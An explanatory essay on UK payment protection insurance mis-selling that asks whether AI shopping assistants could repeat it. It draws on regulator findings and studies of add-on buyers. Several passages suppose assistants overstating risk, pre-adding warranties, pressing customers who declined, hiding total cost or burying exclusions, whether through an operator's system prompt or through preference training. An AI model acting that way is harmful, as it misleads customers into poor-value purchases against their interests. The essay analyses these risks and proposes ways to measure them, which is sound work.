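# Could AI assistants repeat the mis-selling of payment protection insurance?

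## Payment protection insurance, AI assistants and the meaning of overstated need

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments on a loan, credit card or mortgage if the borrower falls ill, has an accident or loses their job. For about two decades British lenders sold it in very large numbers, mostly to people while they were borrowing money. Many buyers did not need it, and some could never have claimed on it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, describes the compensation effort that followed as the largest consumer redress exercise in the country's history. Redress is compensation meant to put customers where they would have been without the mis-sale.

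AI assistants, meaning chatbots and agents built on large language models, can now advise customers on whether to add a warranty to a washing machine or cancellation cover to a flight, much as bank clerks once advised them on PPI. An assistant could overstate a customer's need because the business that runs it has instructed it to. It could also do so without anyone seeking a profit, because its training rewarded answers that sound careful.

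The FCA's *Payment protection insurance explained* estimates that UK firms sold up to 64 million PPI policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Its *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020) reports that since 2011 customers had made over 32.4 million complaints and firms had paid over £38 billion in redress.

None of these totals is a count of mis-sales. The 64 million is the top of the range of 52 million to 64 million in the FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2018) reply. Of the 6.7 million complaints that firms decided between July 2018 and November 2019, 26% concerned people for whom the firm found no PPI policy. Where there had been a policy, firms upheld 87% of complaints. The BBC's *PPI deadline prompted millions of new cases, says regulator* gave that figure as the share of mis-sold policies, but it is too high because it includes people who won only on the separate ground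 that the lender had hidden a large commission. According to the FCA, firms upheld 71% of the complaints they assessed for mis-selling.

### What PPI covered and who sold it

All the major UK banks sold PPI, and so did store card providers, furniture retailers and car finance companies, according to Thomas (2016) in *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service*. Over 90% of the PPI sold in 2007 protected unsecured personal loans, credit cards, mortgages or secured loans, according to *PPI* (2009), the Competition Commission's summary of its two-year inquiry. The firm that sold the policy often did not carry the risk. The Commission, then a UK competition authority, calls a firm that sells PPI alongside its own credit a distributor, and a firm that agrees to pay the claims an underwriter.

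PPI was an add-on, a product that a seller offers while the customer is buying something else. The Competition Commission found that many borrowers did not know they could buy PPI elsewhere and rarely shopped around. This gave lenders a power that the Commission called the point-of-sale advantage.

*Protection money*, published by the consumer magazine Which? in November 2007, explained that policies usually paid out for only 12 months, and that on credit cards they often met only the minimum monthly payment, so the debt never shrank. Even so, Thomas calls the product attractive "at its simplest", and it suited some people, such as borrowers with a mortgage but no savings or sick pay.

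Customers paid for PPI through either a regular monthly premium, as most credit card customers did, or a single premium charged at the start. Firms usually added the single premium to the loan, so borrowers paid interest on the insurance too. Which? compared 48 lenders on a £7,500 loan over five years. PPI added £3,310 to the total repayment at LV=, among the most expensive, raising it from £10,064 to £13,374, and £1,104 at Leeds Building Society, among the cheapest.

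Borrowers could also go on paying interest on a single premium after the cover had ended. Frank Brimson, whose complaint Which? took up, borrowed £8,000 over ten years in 1994, and the lender added a £1,316 premium at 23.9% interest. The policy lasted five years. After the loan was extended by eight years, he faced 13 years of interest on insurance that had run out.

Sellers' duties depended on whether a sale was advised. In an advised sale, the firm recommended the policy and should have taken adequate steps to make sure it suited the customer. In a non-advised sale, the firm left the choice to the customer but had to provide information that was clear, fair and not misleading. A sale could count as advised even if the firm called it non-advised. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our approach to Payment Protection Insurance (PPI) mis-sale complaints* describes a phone call in which the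 representative said at the start that the sale was non-advised, then told the customer, Mr A, that without PPI he "would struggle to cope if anything went wrong". Mr A gave the remark some weight, and the ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms, treated the sale as advised.

The ombudsman also found that a customer had been given advice in an internet sale, because one screen said "we strongly recommend you take out this PPI". Nobody had spoken to the customer, but he said the line had influenced him. Text on a screen can therefore count as advice, and it is most of what an AI assistant produces.

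### Three forms of overstated need

Overstated need means telling customers, or implying, that they need a product more than the facts of their case support. Mis-selling is broader and also includes unfair pressure and hidden costs. Overstated need covers three different faults, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

**Exaggerating the risk** means giving customers a false picture of how often people lose their jobs or washing machines break. A seller can do this without using a number, as in the warning to Mr A. Much sales talk is like this, so anyone checking it has to work out what risk a customer would infer from the words.

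A seller can describe the risk accurately and still overstate the customer's need by recommending cover on which they could not claim. PPI policies commonly required the buyer to be between 18 and 65 and to work at least 16 hours a week, and some excluded the self-employed. The Financial Ombudsman Service gives the case of Ms C, who was 59 when she took out an eight-year loan with a policy that barred anyone who would reach 65 before the end of the term, so she was ineligible from the start. In a milder version, the customer is eligible in general, but the policy excludes the claim they are most likely to make, such as one arising from an illness they already have.

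Whether a complaint succeeds can also depend on what the seller asked. Mrs D told a firm that she worked more than 16 hours a week, but she worked ten. The ombudsman rejected her complaint because the firm had relied on her answer in good faith. A business whose AI assistant never asks about age or work would have no such answer to rely on.

It is a fault to recommend poor-value cover to someone who could meet the loss from savings, even if every statement made is true and every claim is payable. Cover is poor value when its price is high for what it is likely to pay. This is the most disputable of the faults, because judging it takes some arithmetic involving the price, the probability of a claim and the customer's finances.

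### A £60 warranty

An extended warranty is a paid contract that covers repairs beyond a product's normal guarantee. In an invented example, a warranty costs £60 and covers one £300 repair, which the product has a 5% chance of needing.

- The expected payout is 5% of £300, or £15.
- The claims ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, is £15 divided by £60, or 25%.
- The break-even chance is £60 divided by £300, or 20%. Below that, the average buyer pays in more than they get back.

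A hundred buyers would pay £6,000 between them and receive £1,500 of repairs. To make the warranty look like a fair bet, a salesperson would have to exaggerate the risk fourfold, from 5% to 20%. For a buyer whom the small print excludes, the expected payout is zero whatever the failure rate. If a salesperson quotes the 5% honestly but still recommends the warranty to somebody with £2,000 in the bank, following that advice costs the customer £45 on average.

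The warranty can still be sensible for a buyer who could not afford the repair, because the true loss is then bigger than £300. Suppose a self-employed person needs the product for work, and going without it would cost £1,200 in lost jobs and borrowing charges. If the warranty prevents all of that, the break-even chance falls to £60 divided by £1,200, or 5%. The warranty can also be worth buying for someone who knows that their own risk is unusually high, for example because they use the product all day.

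Ordinary risk aversion would not lead a better-off buyer to pay £60 for the warranty. Economists usually explain risk aversion by supposing that an extra pound matters less the more money one has. In a common textbook version, well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, and the most a person with wealth *w* would pay is the price *p* that solves ln(*w* − *p*) = 0.95 ln(*w*) + 0.05 ln(*w* − 300). For someone with £20,000, *p* is about £15.11, eleven pence above the expected payout. It reaches £60 only when *w* is down to roughly £304, so that the repair would take nearly everything the person has. Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, argue more generally that if the curve relating well-being to wealth bends sharply enough to produce noticeable caution over moderate sums, it also predicts absurd caution over very large ones. People may still want to spend £45 on peace of mind, and it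 is not dishonest to sell it to them under that description.

Real claims ratios vary widely. In 2007 Which? reported an official finding that insurers paid out only 20% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 82% for car insurance and 54% for house insurance. In the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025*, the share ranges from 17% for wedding and party insurance to 68% for healthcare cash plans, with gadget insurance at 36%. The invented warranty's ratio would be near the bottom of that range, but not abnormally low.

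The ratio is a rough guide to value, and the FCA calls it only one possible indicator. GAP insurance, which tops up a car insurer's payment when a vehicle is written off, had a ratio of 7% in 2022. Sales fell after the regulator intervened, and in 2024 the ratio passed 100% because claims on old policies kept arriving while insurers collected few new premiums. The ratio is also an average over all customers, so it can't show whether a particular customer was eligible or had savings.

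### How an assistant gets its behaviour

How an assistant talks about a product like this depends mostly on how the developer trains the model and what instructions the operator, the business that deploys the assistant, then gives it.

The relevant part of the developer's work is preference training, which rewards a model for answers that human or automated raters score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people will like a given answer. Third, they have the language model produce many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score highly.

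Raters' preferences could introduce a slant through the reward model. In the standard Bradley–Terry design, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's, so a one-point lead corresponds to about 73%. Suppose 73 raters in 100 prefer a reply ending "you may want the warranty, to be safe" to one ending "you can skip it". The reward model will learn to score the cautious ending about a point higher, and further training will push the assistant towards it, even though no rater found out whether the appliance broke down. Lambert notes that preference training often relies on such proxies for the true objective, and on noisier data than ordinary instruction training. Experiments would be needed to show whether real raters favour caution about purchases.

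The system prompt is added after training and does not change the model itself. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before the customer's messages in each conversation and which the customer normally never sees. A retailer might tell the assistant to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and mention the protection plan to anyone buying a laptop, which is ordinary selling. If the retailer adds "stress how common repairs are", the same model may start giving customers an inflated idea of the risk. Deleting the line should stop this.

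The closest equivalent to a system prompt in the PPI record is a sales script. A customer called Miss G complained that an adviser would not take no for an answer. There was no recording, but the firm still had its script, which prompted the adviser several times to overcome objections. The Financial Ombudsman Service concluded from the script that she had probably faced pressure. A saved system prompt could provide similar evidence.

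### Steering by a seller and caution from training

An AI assistant could overstate a user's need for protection in two ways. The first is steering, where an operator with something to sell writes instructions that favour the sale. The second is trained caution, where preference training leaves the model inclined to recommend protection whoever deploys it, even when nobody would earn anything from the recommendation.

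The PPI case mainly provides evidence about steering. It can show what sellers did when an add-on was very profitable, and how poorly placed customers were to resist. Research on add-on buyers and on advisers who earn commission helps to separate the effect of the seller's incentives from the buyer's weaknesses. But a language model earns no commission, and evidence from bank branches cannot establish that a model will obey a dishonest instruction. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers give models a seller's system prompt and study the resulting advice. These experiments cannot show how many real businesses write such prompts. To learn that, researchers need to examine the assistants that companies have deployed.

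The PPI record is almost no use for studying trained caution, because a firm profited from every sale. The useful evidence is what raters and reward models prefer, and what assistants recommend when the system prompt is neutral or absent. Researchers can measure over-recommendation, which means recommending a product to people who would be better off without it, by changing one fact at a time. With the £60 warranty, they could describe a customer with ample savings, raise the chance of a repair from 1% to 40%, and note where the advice changes from no to yes. The arithmetic supports a change near 20%, so an assistant that changes its advice at 5% is over-recommending. The test would also need customers who could not afford the repair, because otherwise an assistant that advised everyone against insurance would get a perfect score.

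Researchers can then measure steering by running the same cases with and without a seller's instructions and finding the difference between the two sets of answers. Any over-recommendation that remains without the instructions must come from the model's training. It could come from preference training or from the vast amounts of ordinary text that models learn from, which include a fair amount of advertising. To attribute it to preference training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that stage.

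The routes could overlap. A retailer might deploy a model that already tends to recommend warranties, write a neutral system prompt, and benefit from the extra sales. An investigator who looked only for a bad instruction in the prompt would find nothing wrong.

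## What official investigations found about how PPI was sold

Four bodies investigated the selling of PPI between 2005 and 2010. Citizens Advice, a charity whose local bureaux give free advice, gathered cases from people it had advised. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated financial firms before the FCA, visited firms and sent out undercover shoppers. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a consumer and competition authority, compared the premiums insurers collected with the claims they paid. The Competition Commission examined why rivals were not undercutting the lenders. Their findings largely agree about what went wrong, but casework, visits to firms and market data are all poor evidence of what share of policies firms mis-sold.

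### Casework from people in debt

*Protection racket* (Tutton and Hopwood Road, 2005) analysed 564 cases that 269 Citizens Advice bureaux had submitted between January 2004 and April 2005. Some clients had bought cover that excluded them from the first day. A Staffordshire man who was registered blind and living on income support borrowed £19,000 from a high street bank, with a PPI premium of £3,500. He had no job, and his disability predated the policy. When the bureau asked for a refund, the bank replied that it had sold the policy in good faith, because he had some sight and did not use a cane or a guide dog. A 93-year-old woman in Cambridgeshire had paid about £1,200 in premiums over the years, but when she went into hospital and tried to claim, the insurer told her she was too old.

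Exclusions also affected people of working age. Many policies excluded or restricted claims for back pain and mental illness, two of the most common reasons for being off work. Some covered mental illness only if a consultant psychiatrist was treating the claimant, although family doctors treat 90% of people with mental health problems. Insurers could have written better terms, since four of the eight policies that Tutton and Hopwood Road compared had no special exclusion for either condition.

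Even a successful claim might barely reduce the debt. Suppose someone owes £1,000 on a credit card charging 2.2% a month, and the PPI pays 3% of the balance each month. In the first month the insurer pays £30, but £22 goes on interest and about £7 on the premium, leaving less than £1 to reduce the debt. Tutton and Hopwood Road calculated that after a year of such payments the borrower would still owe £988, having paid about £85 in premiums.

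The industry replied that 85% of PPI claims succeeded, but in a 2001 survey of Citizens Advice's debt clients, 85% of claims failed. Both figures may be right. Tutton and Hopwood Road point out that the charity's clients are more likely than the general public to have low or unstable incomes and poor health, so exclusions would affect them more often. The industry's figure also leaves out people who never claimed because their policy didn't cover what had happened to them. Clients in the survey could claim on only about a quarter of the debts that carried PPI.

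Casework like this can show that a practice existed and that it occurred in banks, car finance and catalogues, but not how common it was. Suppose lenders had mis-sold one policy in ten, and the victims were 20 times as likely as other buyers to visit a bureau. Victims would then make up 69% of the PPI customers that advisers saw. If lenders had mis-sold half of all policies, the figure would be 95%, so advisers would see mostly victims in either case.

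### How much of the premium came back

Citizens Advice took its evidence to the OFT as a super-complaint, a formal request from a consumer body to examine a whole market. The OFT's study began in April 2006. Which? later publicised the study's best-known finding, that PPI had a claims ratio of about 20%, far below those for car and home insurance. AM Online, a motor trade publication, quoted the OFT's estimate that the market was worth £5.5 billion a year in gross premiums. On those figures, about £1.1 billion a year went back to customers as claims, and £4.4 billion went on commission, running costs and profit.

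The exact ratios depend on the data, but PPI's is well below those for motor and household insurance in all the figures cited here. When the OFT announced its study, it put motor insurance at 74%, eight points lower than it did later, and household insurance at 55.2%, according to MPA's *OFT to carry out market study of PPI sector*. In 2008 the Competition Commission put the PPI ratio lower still, at 14%, The Independent reported.

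Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The economy in the early 2000s was fairly good for borrowers, so insurers had few redundancies to pay for, and an insurer that prices for a recession will have a low ratio in good years. But CMS Law-Now's *PPI OFT consults on market reference to the CC* (2006), a law firm's summary, reports that the OFT also found that commission rates were high, while costs did not seem to be. Recession risk does not explain why so much of the premium went to the firm that made the sale.

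The OFT also found signs of misleading sales talk. According to Professional Adviser's *OFT refers PPI market to Competition Commission*, some borrowers assumed that taking PPI would help their credit application, and others were given that impression or told so outright.

### What undercover shoppers found

The FSA began regulating insurance sales on 14 January 2005. It published thematic reviews of PPI, each covering many firms, in November 2005, October 2006 and September 2007. For the first, it visited firms and sent researchers posing as customers, known as mystery shoppers, during the summer of 2005. Sales of regular-premium PPI with prime mortgages, which go to borrowers with good credit records, generally complied with the rules, according to CMS Law-Now's *FSA update on payment protection insurance*. Telephone sales were much worse, and MPA's *Mystery shopping reveals PPI mayhem*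 reported that most firms selling by phone gave too little information about exclusions.

By October 2006 some firms had improved, but the FSA still had three widespread concerns, according to a summary by CMS Law-Now. Many firms did not tell customers clearly that PPI was optional or what its full cost would be. Customers did not learn enough about what the policy excluded, and some firms recommended policies without collecting the information they needed, such as what cover the customer already had. When customers could choose between a regular and a single premium, firms sometimes slanted the conversation towards the single premium even when it did not suit the customer.

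Compliance was generally worst among firms whose main business was not finance, such as furniture shops, which offered credit as a sideline and sold PPI as an add-on to it. An online retailer is in the same position if its AI assistant mentions a protection plan while helping somebody choose a sofa.

The 2007 review again found widespread failings. The Independent's *Lenders aren't getting the message on PPI mis-selling, says the FSA* described mystery shopping at 150 firms, but that figure probably includes every firm the regulator looked at by any method. The Financial Services Authority's *The assessment and redress of Payment Protection Insurance complaints* (2010) lists 52 undercover visits and calls at 19 firms in the 2005 exercise, and 114 at fewer firms in the 2007 one. In both exercises, most of the visits and calls exposed at least one failing, and many exposed several.

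Life Insurance International reported the results of an FSA exercise on single-premium PPI sold in branches with an unsecured loan. Very few shoppers heard that the premium would be added to the loan and charged interest. Only half said anyone had told them about the main exclusions.

These samples are small. The 2005 exercise averaged fewer than three shops per firm, too few to rank the firms or to put a reliable percentage on the whole market. A failing also did not necessarily make a sale harmful, since a shopper might hear too little about a policy that would have suited them. But the shoppers had no grievance and were not seeking compensation, so their visits are better evidence of routine poor selling than any number of complaints.

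### Little competition at the point of sale

The OFT referred the PPI market to the Competition Commission in February 2007. The Commission left mis-selling to the FSA and examined why PPI was so expensive. It concluded in *PPI — Final report* (2009) that firms selling PPI alongside credit faced little or no competition for those customers. The UK had more than 12 million policies by then, and lenders had sold the vast majority of them alongside the credit.

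The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) found that lenders did not try to win customers from one another on the price or quality of their PPI. Borrowers had trouble comparing policies because terms and pricing structures varied and an accurate price took time to obtain. Those who wanted to switch later faced costs, particularly with single-premium policies, or risked a period without cover. Lenders also had the advantage of offering PPI when they sold the loan. Barclays challenged the Commission's report before a tribunal, which made the Commission reconsider one of its remedies but upheld the finding on competition.

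Professional Adviser's *PPI study highlights fresh TCF concern* reported that just 12% of personal loan customers surveyed for the inquiry had compared PPI policies. Of those who had not, 73% believed they could buy only from their lender. Together, these figures imply that nearly two-thirds of personal loan customers with PPI thought they had no alternative seller. In the Competition Commission's *PPI provisional findings* (2008), inquiry chairman Peter Davis said most consumers concentrated on the loan and then made "a snap decision" about the insurance.

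Customers also had reasons to buy PPI and the loan together. In a later survey for the Commission, personal loan customers put a value of £9 a month on taking out PPI with the loan instead of ringing back a day later. The average premium was £30.50. The Commission thought the survey's valuations were on the high side, but they do suggest that some people knowingly paid extra to avoid a second call. An assistant that handles the whole purchase in one conversation would appeal to the same people. The Commission still concluded that lenders should have to wait before selling PPI to their borrowers. The resulting ban lasted until November 2026, when the Competition and Markets Authority revoked it.

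### The regulator's list of common failings

In August 2010 the FSA published the final version of an open letter to trade associations listing 15 common failings in PPI sales. The FSA had drawn these from its thematic reviews, mystery shopping and enforcement cases. Eleven of the 15 were entirely things the firm did not say or do. Checking an AI assistant only for false statements would therefore miss most of these failings.

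The failings fall into four broad groups: pressuring customers and hiding that PPI was optional, not checking whether they were eligible for it or needed it, hiding its cost, and hiding its exclusions. Giving inaccurate information or not handing over the required documents could belong to any of these groups.

#### Pressure and hidden optionality

Some firms pressed customers to buy. Others included PPI in the loan quotation without asking, or led borrowers to believe that the policy was compulsory or would improve their chances of getting the loan. In a 2002 mystery-shopping exercise cited by the Financial Services Authority, the Consumers' Association (the organisation behind Which?) found that 58% of personal loan quotations included PPI automatically, and that in a third of those cases the seller did not mention it.

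An assistant could do the same by putting a warranty in the basket and asking the customer to confirm the total. It could bring the warranty up again after the customer declined it, or say that orders with protection "tend to go through more smoothly". It could also fail to explain that the warranty was optional or that the customer could cancel during a cooling-off period.

The list also covers firms that gave advice during a sale they called non-advised, as in Mr A's phone call. Expressing an opinion on the merits of buying was enough to count as advice. An assistant will find that hard to avoid, because users will naturally ask "should I get it?" The reply "Most people in your position find it worthwhile" would be an opinion, and probably an unfounded one.

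#### No check of eligibility or need

A firm had to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers bought only policies they could claim on. If it gave advice, it also had to find out what they needed. The FSA's examples of what to ask about include existing insurance, sick pay from an employer, savings, medical conditions, whether the customer could afford the premium, and whether their circumstances were likely to change. If the policy had a single premium, the firm should also have asked whether the customer might repay the loan early.

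Tutton and Hopwood Road explain that lenders usually classed their PPI sales as non-advised, which reduced the assessment of needs to a printed statement that the product met the needs of people who wanted their repayments covered if they fell ill or lost their job. This was useless as an assessment because it applied to every customer.

An assistant fails in the same way if it answers "yes, I'd add the cover" without asking the customer anything. For a washing machine warranty, it would need to know at least whether the customer could pay for a repair and whether they already had cover elsewhere. For travel or income insurance, it would also need to ask about health, age and work.

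Sometimes the seller already has information showing that a policy is unsuitable. A Warwickshire man applying for a loan sent the lender his employment contract, which stated that he was a casual worker. The lender sold him PPI that did not cover casual workers. An assistant that can see a customer's order history, or an earlier message in which they mentioned being self-employed, is in a similar position. Tutton and Hopwood Road proposed that no sale should go through until the borrower had completed a questionnaire listing every circumstance that might make the policy unsuitable. A chatbot could ask those questions at almost no cost, so a business would have little excuse for leaving them out.

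#### Hidden cost

Firms quoted the monthly price of a policy without the total, or did not explain that the premium would be added to the loan and attract interest. A woman in Greater Manchester thought she was borrowing £20,000 to consolidate her debts. The loan was for £27,000 because it included £7,000 for PPI, and she was to repay £284 a month for 300 months, or £85,200 in total. The insurance's share of the repayments was about £22,000. She could no longer cancel by the time she worked this out.

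The FSA also considered it a failing to sell a single-premium policy that would cost more, including interest, than the customer could ever receive from it, excluding any life cover. Some lenders argued that the life cover justified the price. The FSA replied that customers could usually buy life cover separately for much less, and that people who understood the figures would not have bought the policy.

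An assistant would do this by saying that a plan costs "only £2.50 a month". That may be accurate, but the customer also needs to know that a five-year plan costs £150 in total and that the appliance cost £300. If the customer is paying in instalments, the assistant would also have to give the interest on the plan.

#### Hidden exclusions

Lenders advertised "peace of mind" and left the exceptions to the small print. The FSA expected firms to point out the significant exclusions that would tend to affect customers' decisions in general. If a firm gave advice, it also had to mention any exclusions particularly relevant to that customer. If cover would end before the loan did, the firm had to disclose that too.

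In a sale conducted mainly by speech, a salesperson who described the benefits aloud also had to give an adequate account of the limitations, for example by explaining them aloud or by pointing out the relevant text and giving the customer time to read it. Handing over a document alone was not enough. The rule does not transfer directly to a written chat, but an AI assistant could easily create the same imbalance. For example, it might list four things that a plan covers in a friendly paragraph but mention that the plan excludes accidental damage only in the linked terms and conditions.

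### Commission and bonuses

Lenders had a strong reason to sell this way. Store card companies charged customers three to four times the net rate they paid underwriters for PPI, according to Competition Commission figures that Tutton and Hopwood Road cite. They therefore kept between two-thirds and three-quarters of the premium, before their own costs. PPI brought in between 9% and 20% of their revenue. Lloyds TSB alone reported £377 million in commission from broking this kind of insurance in 2004.

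The Competition Commission estimated that in 2006 the 12 largest distributors made £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital on £3.5 billion of premiums, or 40p of every pound customers paid, Retail Banker International reported. The Commission put their return on equity at 490%, probably because distributors need little capital to sell cover that another firm underwrites.

Citizens Advice suggested that customers overpaid by up to £3 billion a year, the OFT by up to £1 billion, and the Competition Commission by over £1.4 billion. The Citizens Advice figure is the crudest, since it starts from estimates that premiums were about three times the cost of cover and makes little allowance for operating costs. The Commission also found evidence that high PPI prices were subsidising the interest rates on some firms' personal loans. Borrowers who declined the insurance would also have got the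 cheaper loans, at the expense of those who bought it.

Commission explains why a bank wanted PPI sales, but the salesperson did not receive that commission. Bonuses are the obvious way for a bank to give its staff a similar incentive. Tutton and Hopwood Road considered whether performance incentives had led staff to put sales volume above customers' interests, but concluded that their evidence left this unclear. Clients at an advice bureau can report what a salesperson told them, but they have no way of knowing how the salesperson was paid. The regulator reviewed sales incentives in 2012 and fined Lloyds over its incentives in 2013, when nearly all PPI sales had already been made.

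The evidence for the lender's motive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how lenders passed that motive on to individual staff. Passing it on to an AI assistant is simpler. A retailer that earns a large share of each warranty premium can write the sales target into the system prompt, rather than design a bonus scheme and hope that thousands of employees respond to it.

### The dispute over retrospective standards

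Firms did not accept that they had broken the rules on this scale. In their responses to the FSA's 2010 consultation, many argued that the regulator had changed its view of fair selling and was now applying the new view to old sales. The FSA had written detailed rules for insurance sales in 2005 and replaced them in 2008. These firms argued that if it had wanted them to explain, for example, that a policy would expire before the loan, it could have required this in either set of rules. Instead, they said, it was filling the gaps afterwards with its general Principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly, and had never explained what those Principles required of PPI sellers.

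The Financial Services Authority replied that the Principles had applied to every PPI sale since January 2005, whether or not a detailed rule dealt with the same issue, and that firms were responsible for working out how to comply. It also denied that the standards had come as a surprise. In all three thematic reviews, it had criticised pressure selling and unclear information about whether PPI was optional, and had told firms to be clearer about whether they were giving advice. The regulator also pointed to a rule that had always required firms to quote the total premium, in response to the claim that nobody had told them to do so before 2008.

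The reply is convincing on the worst practices, because banks should have known without a specific rule not to tell borrowers that optional insurance was compulsory. It is less convincing on borderline practices, and the FSA conceded some points there. The FSA had originally listed not telling customers that they could cancel without penalty during the cooling-off period as a failing. After the consultation, it accepted that, for most sales under the 2005 rules, neither those rules nor the Principles had required this, and it changed the text. It also narrowed the failing about poor refunds on early cancellation to cases where the information was likely to matter to the customer.

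Firms also objected that the FSA had found failings mostly at companies it was already disciplining. The regulator replied by citing its mystery shopping and the Competition Commission's research, and added that the ombudsman had upheld over 80% of more than 60,000 PPI complaints. Many complaints were therefore justified, but people who complain, like people who visit an advice bureau, are not a random sample of buyers. The FSA claimed only that "some significant proportion" of the dissatisfaction reflected real harm.

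The argument was hardest to make for sales before January 2005, which made up about two-thirds of the total. The FSA had not regulated those sales and admitted that it had less evidence about them. Most of the period covered by Citizens Advice's casework also falls before that date. But an industry code had already committed its members, who included a majority of the firms selling insurance, to "act fairly and reasonably" and to give customers enough information for an informed decision. The 2002 mystery shopping gives some idea of how well they kept to it. Only a third of the shoppers were asked about their employment, and no seller raised existing medical conditions unprompted. The code did not cover details such as how to present a price, though, and for these older sales the FSA's new provisions on assessing complaints were only guidance.

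## Studies of add-on buyers and of advisers paid by commission

In every PPI sale, the lender had a strong reason to sell and the borrower was focused on the loan, so official investigators could not tell how much each contributed to the harm. Researchers have since studied buyers and sellers separately. Some tested shoppers on a screen with no salesperson, or used purchase records to infer what people must believe about risk to pay the prices they do. Others sent trained customers to financial advisers and insurance agents and recorded the advice.

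### Five ways of selling the same insurance

In *How does selling insurance as an add-on affect consumer decisions?*, Iscenko, Duke and colleagues (2014) tested the add-on format without any sales talk. For the FCA, they asked 1,514 members of YouGov's UK survey panel to shop online for a boiler, a tablet, a laptop, a luxury holiday and 12 days' car hire. Each purchase carried a risk that participants could insure against. They knew how likely the loss was and what it would cost; for example, four in 100 boiler buyers would need an emergency repair. Up to 11 shops sold each product, and participants had to wait at least five seconds to see another shop's offer. They earned from 8p to almost £5 for finding good deals.

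All the policies for a given product offered the same full cover, so anyone who wanted insurance only had to look for the cheapest one. Prices ranged from 0.9 to five times the fair premium (the expected payout). Iscenko and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five sales formats.

| Format | Insurance buyers who took the first offer they saw | Average price paid for insurance | Participants who missed the cheapest deal open to them |
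|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sold on its own | 16% | £72 | 4% |
| Add-on price shown beside the product price | 17% | £89 | 17% |
| Add-on revealed after choosing the product | 65% | £102 | 24% |
| As above, with rival insurers' offers alongside | 7% | £65 | 20% |
| As above, with rival offers one click away | 14% | £71 | 20% |

The prices are in the experiment's own pounds, and the fair premium averaged about £41. Not all the prices are comparable, because participants who could see rival insurers had twice as many policies to choose from.

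The second and third formats differed only in when the insurance appeared. Participants who learned of it late could still return to any shop they had already visited and check the add-on there in two clicks, without waiting. Most did not, and they paid £13 more on average. They also accepted 23% of the offers priced at more than 4.5 times the fair premium, compared with 5% among people who saw both prices from the start.

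Yet people were no more likely to buy insurance when it appeared late (about 69%) than when it appeared early (74%). The harm came from the prices buyers accepted, and it occurred even though everyone knew the true risk and nobody had exaggerated it. An assistant that never says anything false could do the same harm by mentioning insurance only after the customer has chosen a laptop.

Small obstacles to comparing offers mattered too. When participants had to click once to see rival offers, the share buying the add-on rose from 25% to 30%, even though its average price rose from £74 to £86. Quoting the price of an annual policy by the month cut the average number of insurance offers people looked at from 4.68 to 3.94. Monthly pricing didn't make them keener to buy, and more of them changed their minds when they saw the yearly total. A line like "only £2.50 a month" may therefore harm buyers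 mainly by discouraging comparison.

Iscenko and colleagues caution that an experiment like this is better at identifying the worse format than at measuring how much worse it would be in a real shop. They argue that real shoppers would make more mistakes because real policies differ in quality as well as price. That is plausible, though people may take more care when more than £5 is at stake.

The experiment was part of a wider FCA study of travel, home emergency, GAP, personal accident and gadget insurance. Insurance Times' *Regulator releases final findings into the general insurance sector* reported the FCA's conclusion that selling cover as an add-on has a "clear impact" on behaviour. Many customers were getting poor value from both add-ons and stand-alone policies. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *FCA's first market study finds little value-add in uncompetitive insurance add-ons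 market* (2014), insurers did not make high profits on either kind of policy, while distributors made much more on add-ons. PPI profits had also gone mainly to the firm that controlled the sale. The FCA responded with proposals that included a ban on pre-ticked boxes.

### Why people overpay to avoid small losses

The FCA's participants knew the odds, which real buyers usually have to guess. Buyers also pay a lot to avoid modest losses even when the insurance is not an add-on. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied the deductibles that American customers chose for their home insurance. A deductible, which British insurers call an excess, is the part of a claim that the customer pays. Most customers chose a low one, although the extra premium was well above what they could expect to save.

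Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, cite a common choice from Sydnor's data. Many customers paid $100 to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500, although their claim rate was below 5%. The expected saving was less than $25, so they paid over four times the extra cover's expected value, about the same mark-up as on the invented £60 warranty. Sydnor found that ordinary risk aversion could explain such choices only if it were implausibly strong, as Rabin and Thaler's argument would predict.

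These customers may have overestimated the chance of a claim, or they may have known the odds and still given a small chance too much weight, as many people do in experiments with gambles. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, found that deductible choices were consistent with people treating small probabilities as much larger than they are. Records of what people bought cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for advice because telling customers the true failure rate would correct a wrong belief, but might not help someone who already knew the rate.

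#### Televisions and the failure rate

Abito and Salant tried to separate them. They began with the records of a large US electronics retailer from 1998 to 2004, when about a quarter of its television buyers took an extended warranty. The average warranty buyer paid at least $90 to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400, so the expected payout was no more than $28.

To distinguish misjudged odds from risk aversion, Abito and Salant compared televisions with similar failure rates but different prices. Suppose someone would pay $60 to cover a $400 repair that has a 5% chance of being needed. They may be treating the chance as 15%, or they may know it is 5% and be very averse to risk. For a $600 repair, they would pay $90 under the first explanation and $101 under the second, because the extra that a risk-averse person will pay grows faster than the loss. The shop's data fitted the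 first explanation. Buyers behaved as if a 5% chance of failure were about 13%, and risk aversion explained almost nothing. Abito and Salant assumed that a repair would cost as much as the television. If buyers expected it to cost half as much, they must have been treating the 5% chance as 25%.

Abito and Salant then ran experiments online. In a preliminary survey, 4.9% of the televisions that participants had recently bought had needed a repair. A separate group of 1,001 people imagined buying a $600 television. Among those asked to guess its chance of needing a repair within three years, the average guesses were 13% to 15% and the median was 10%. The median amount they would pay for a warranty was $50. Others first read that an expert friend had put the chance at 5%, and the median amount they would pay was $25.

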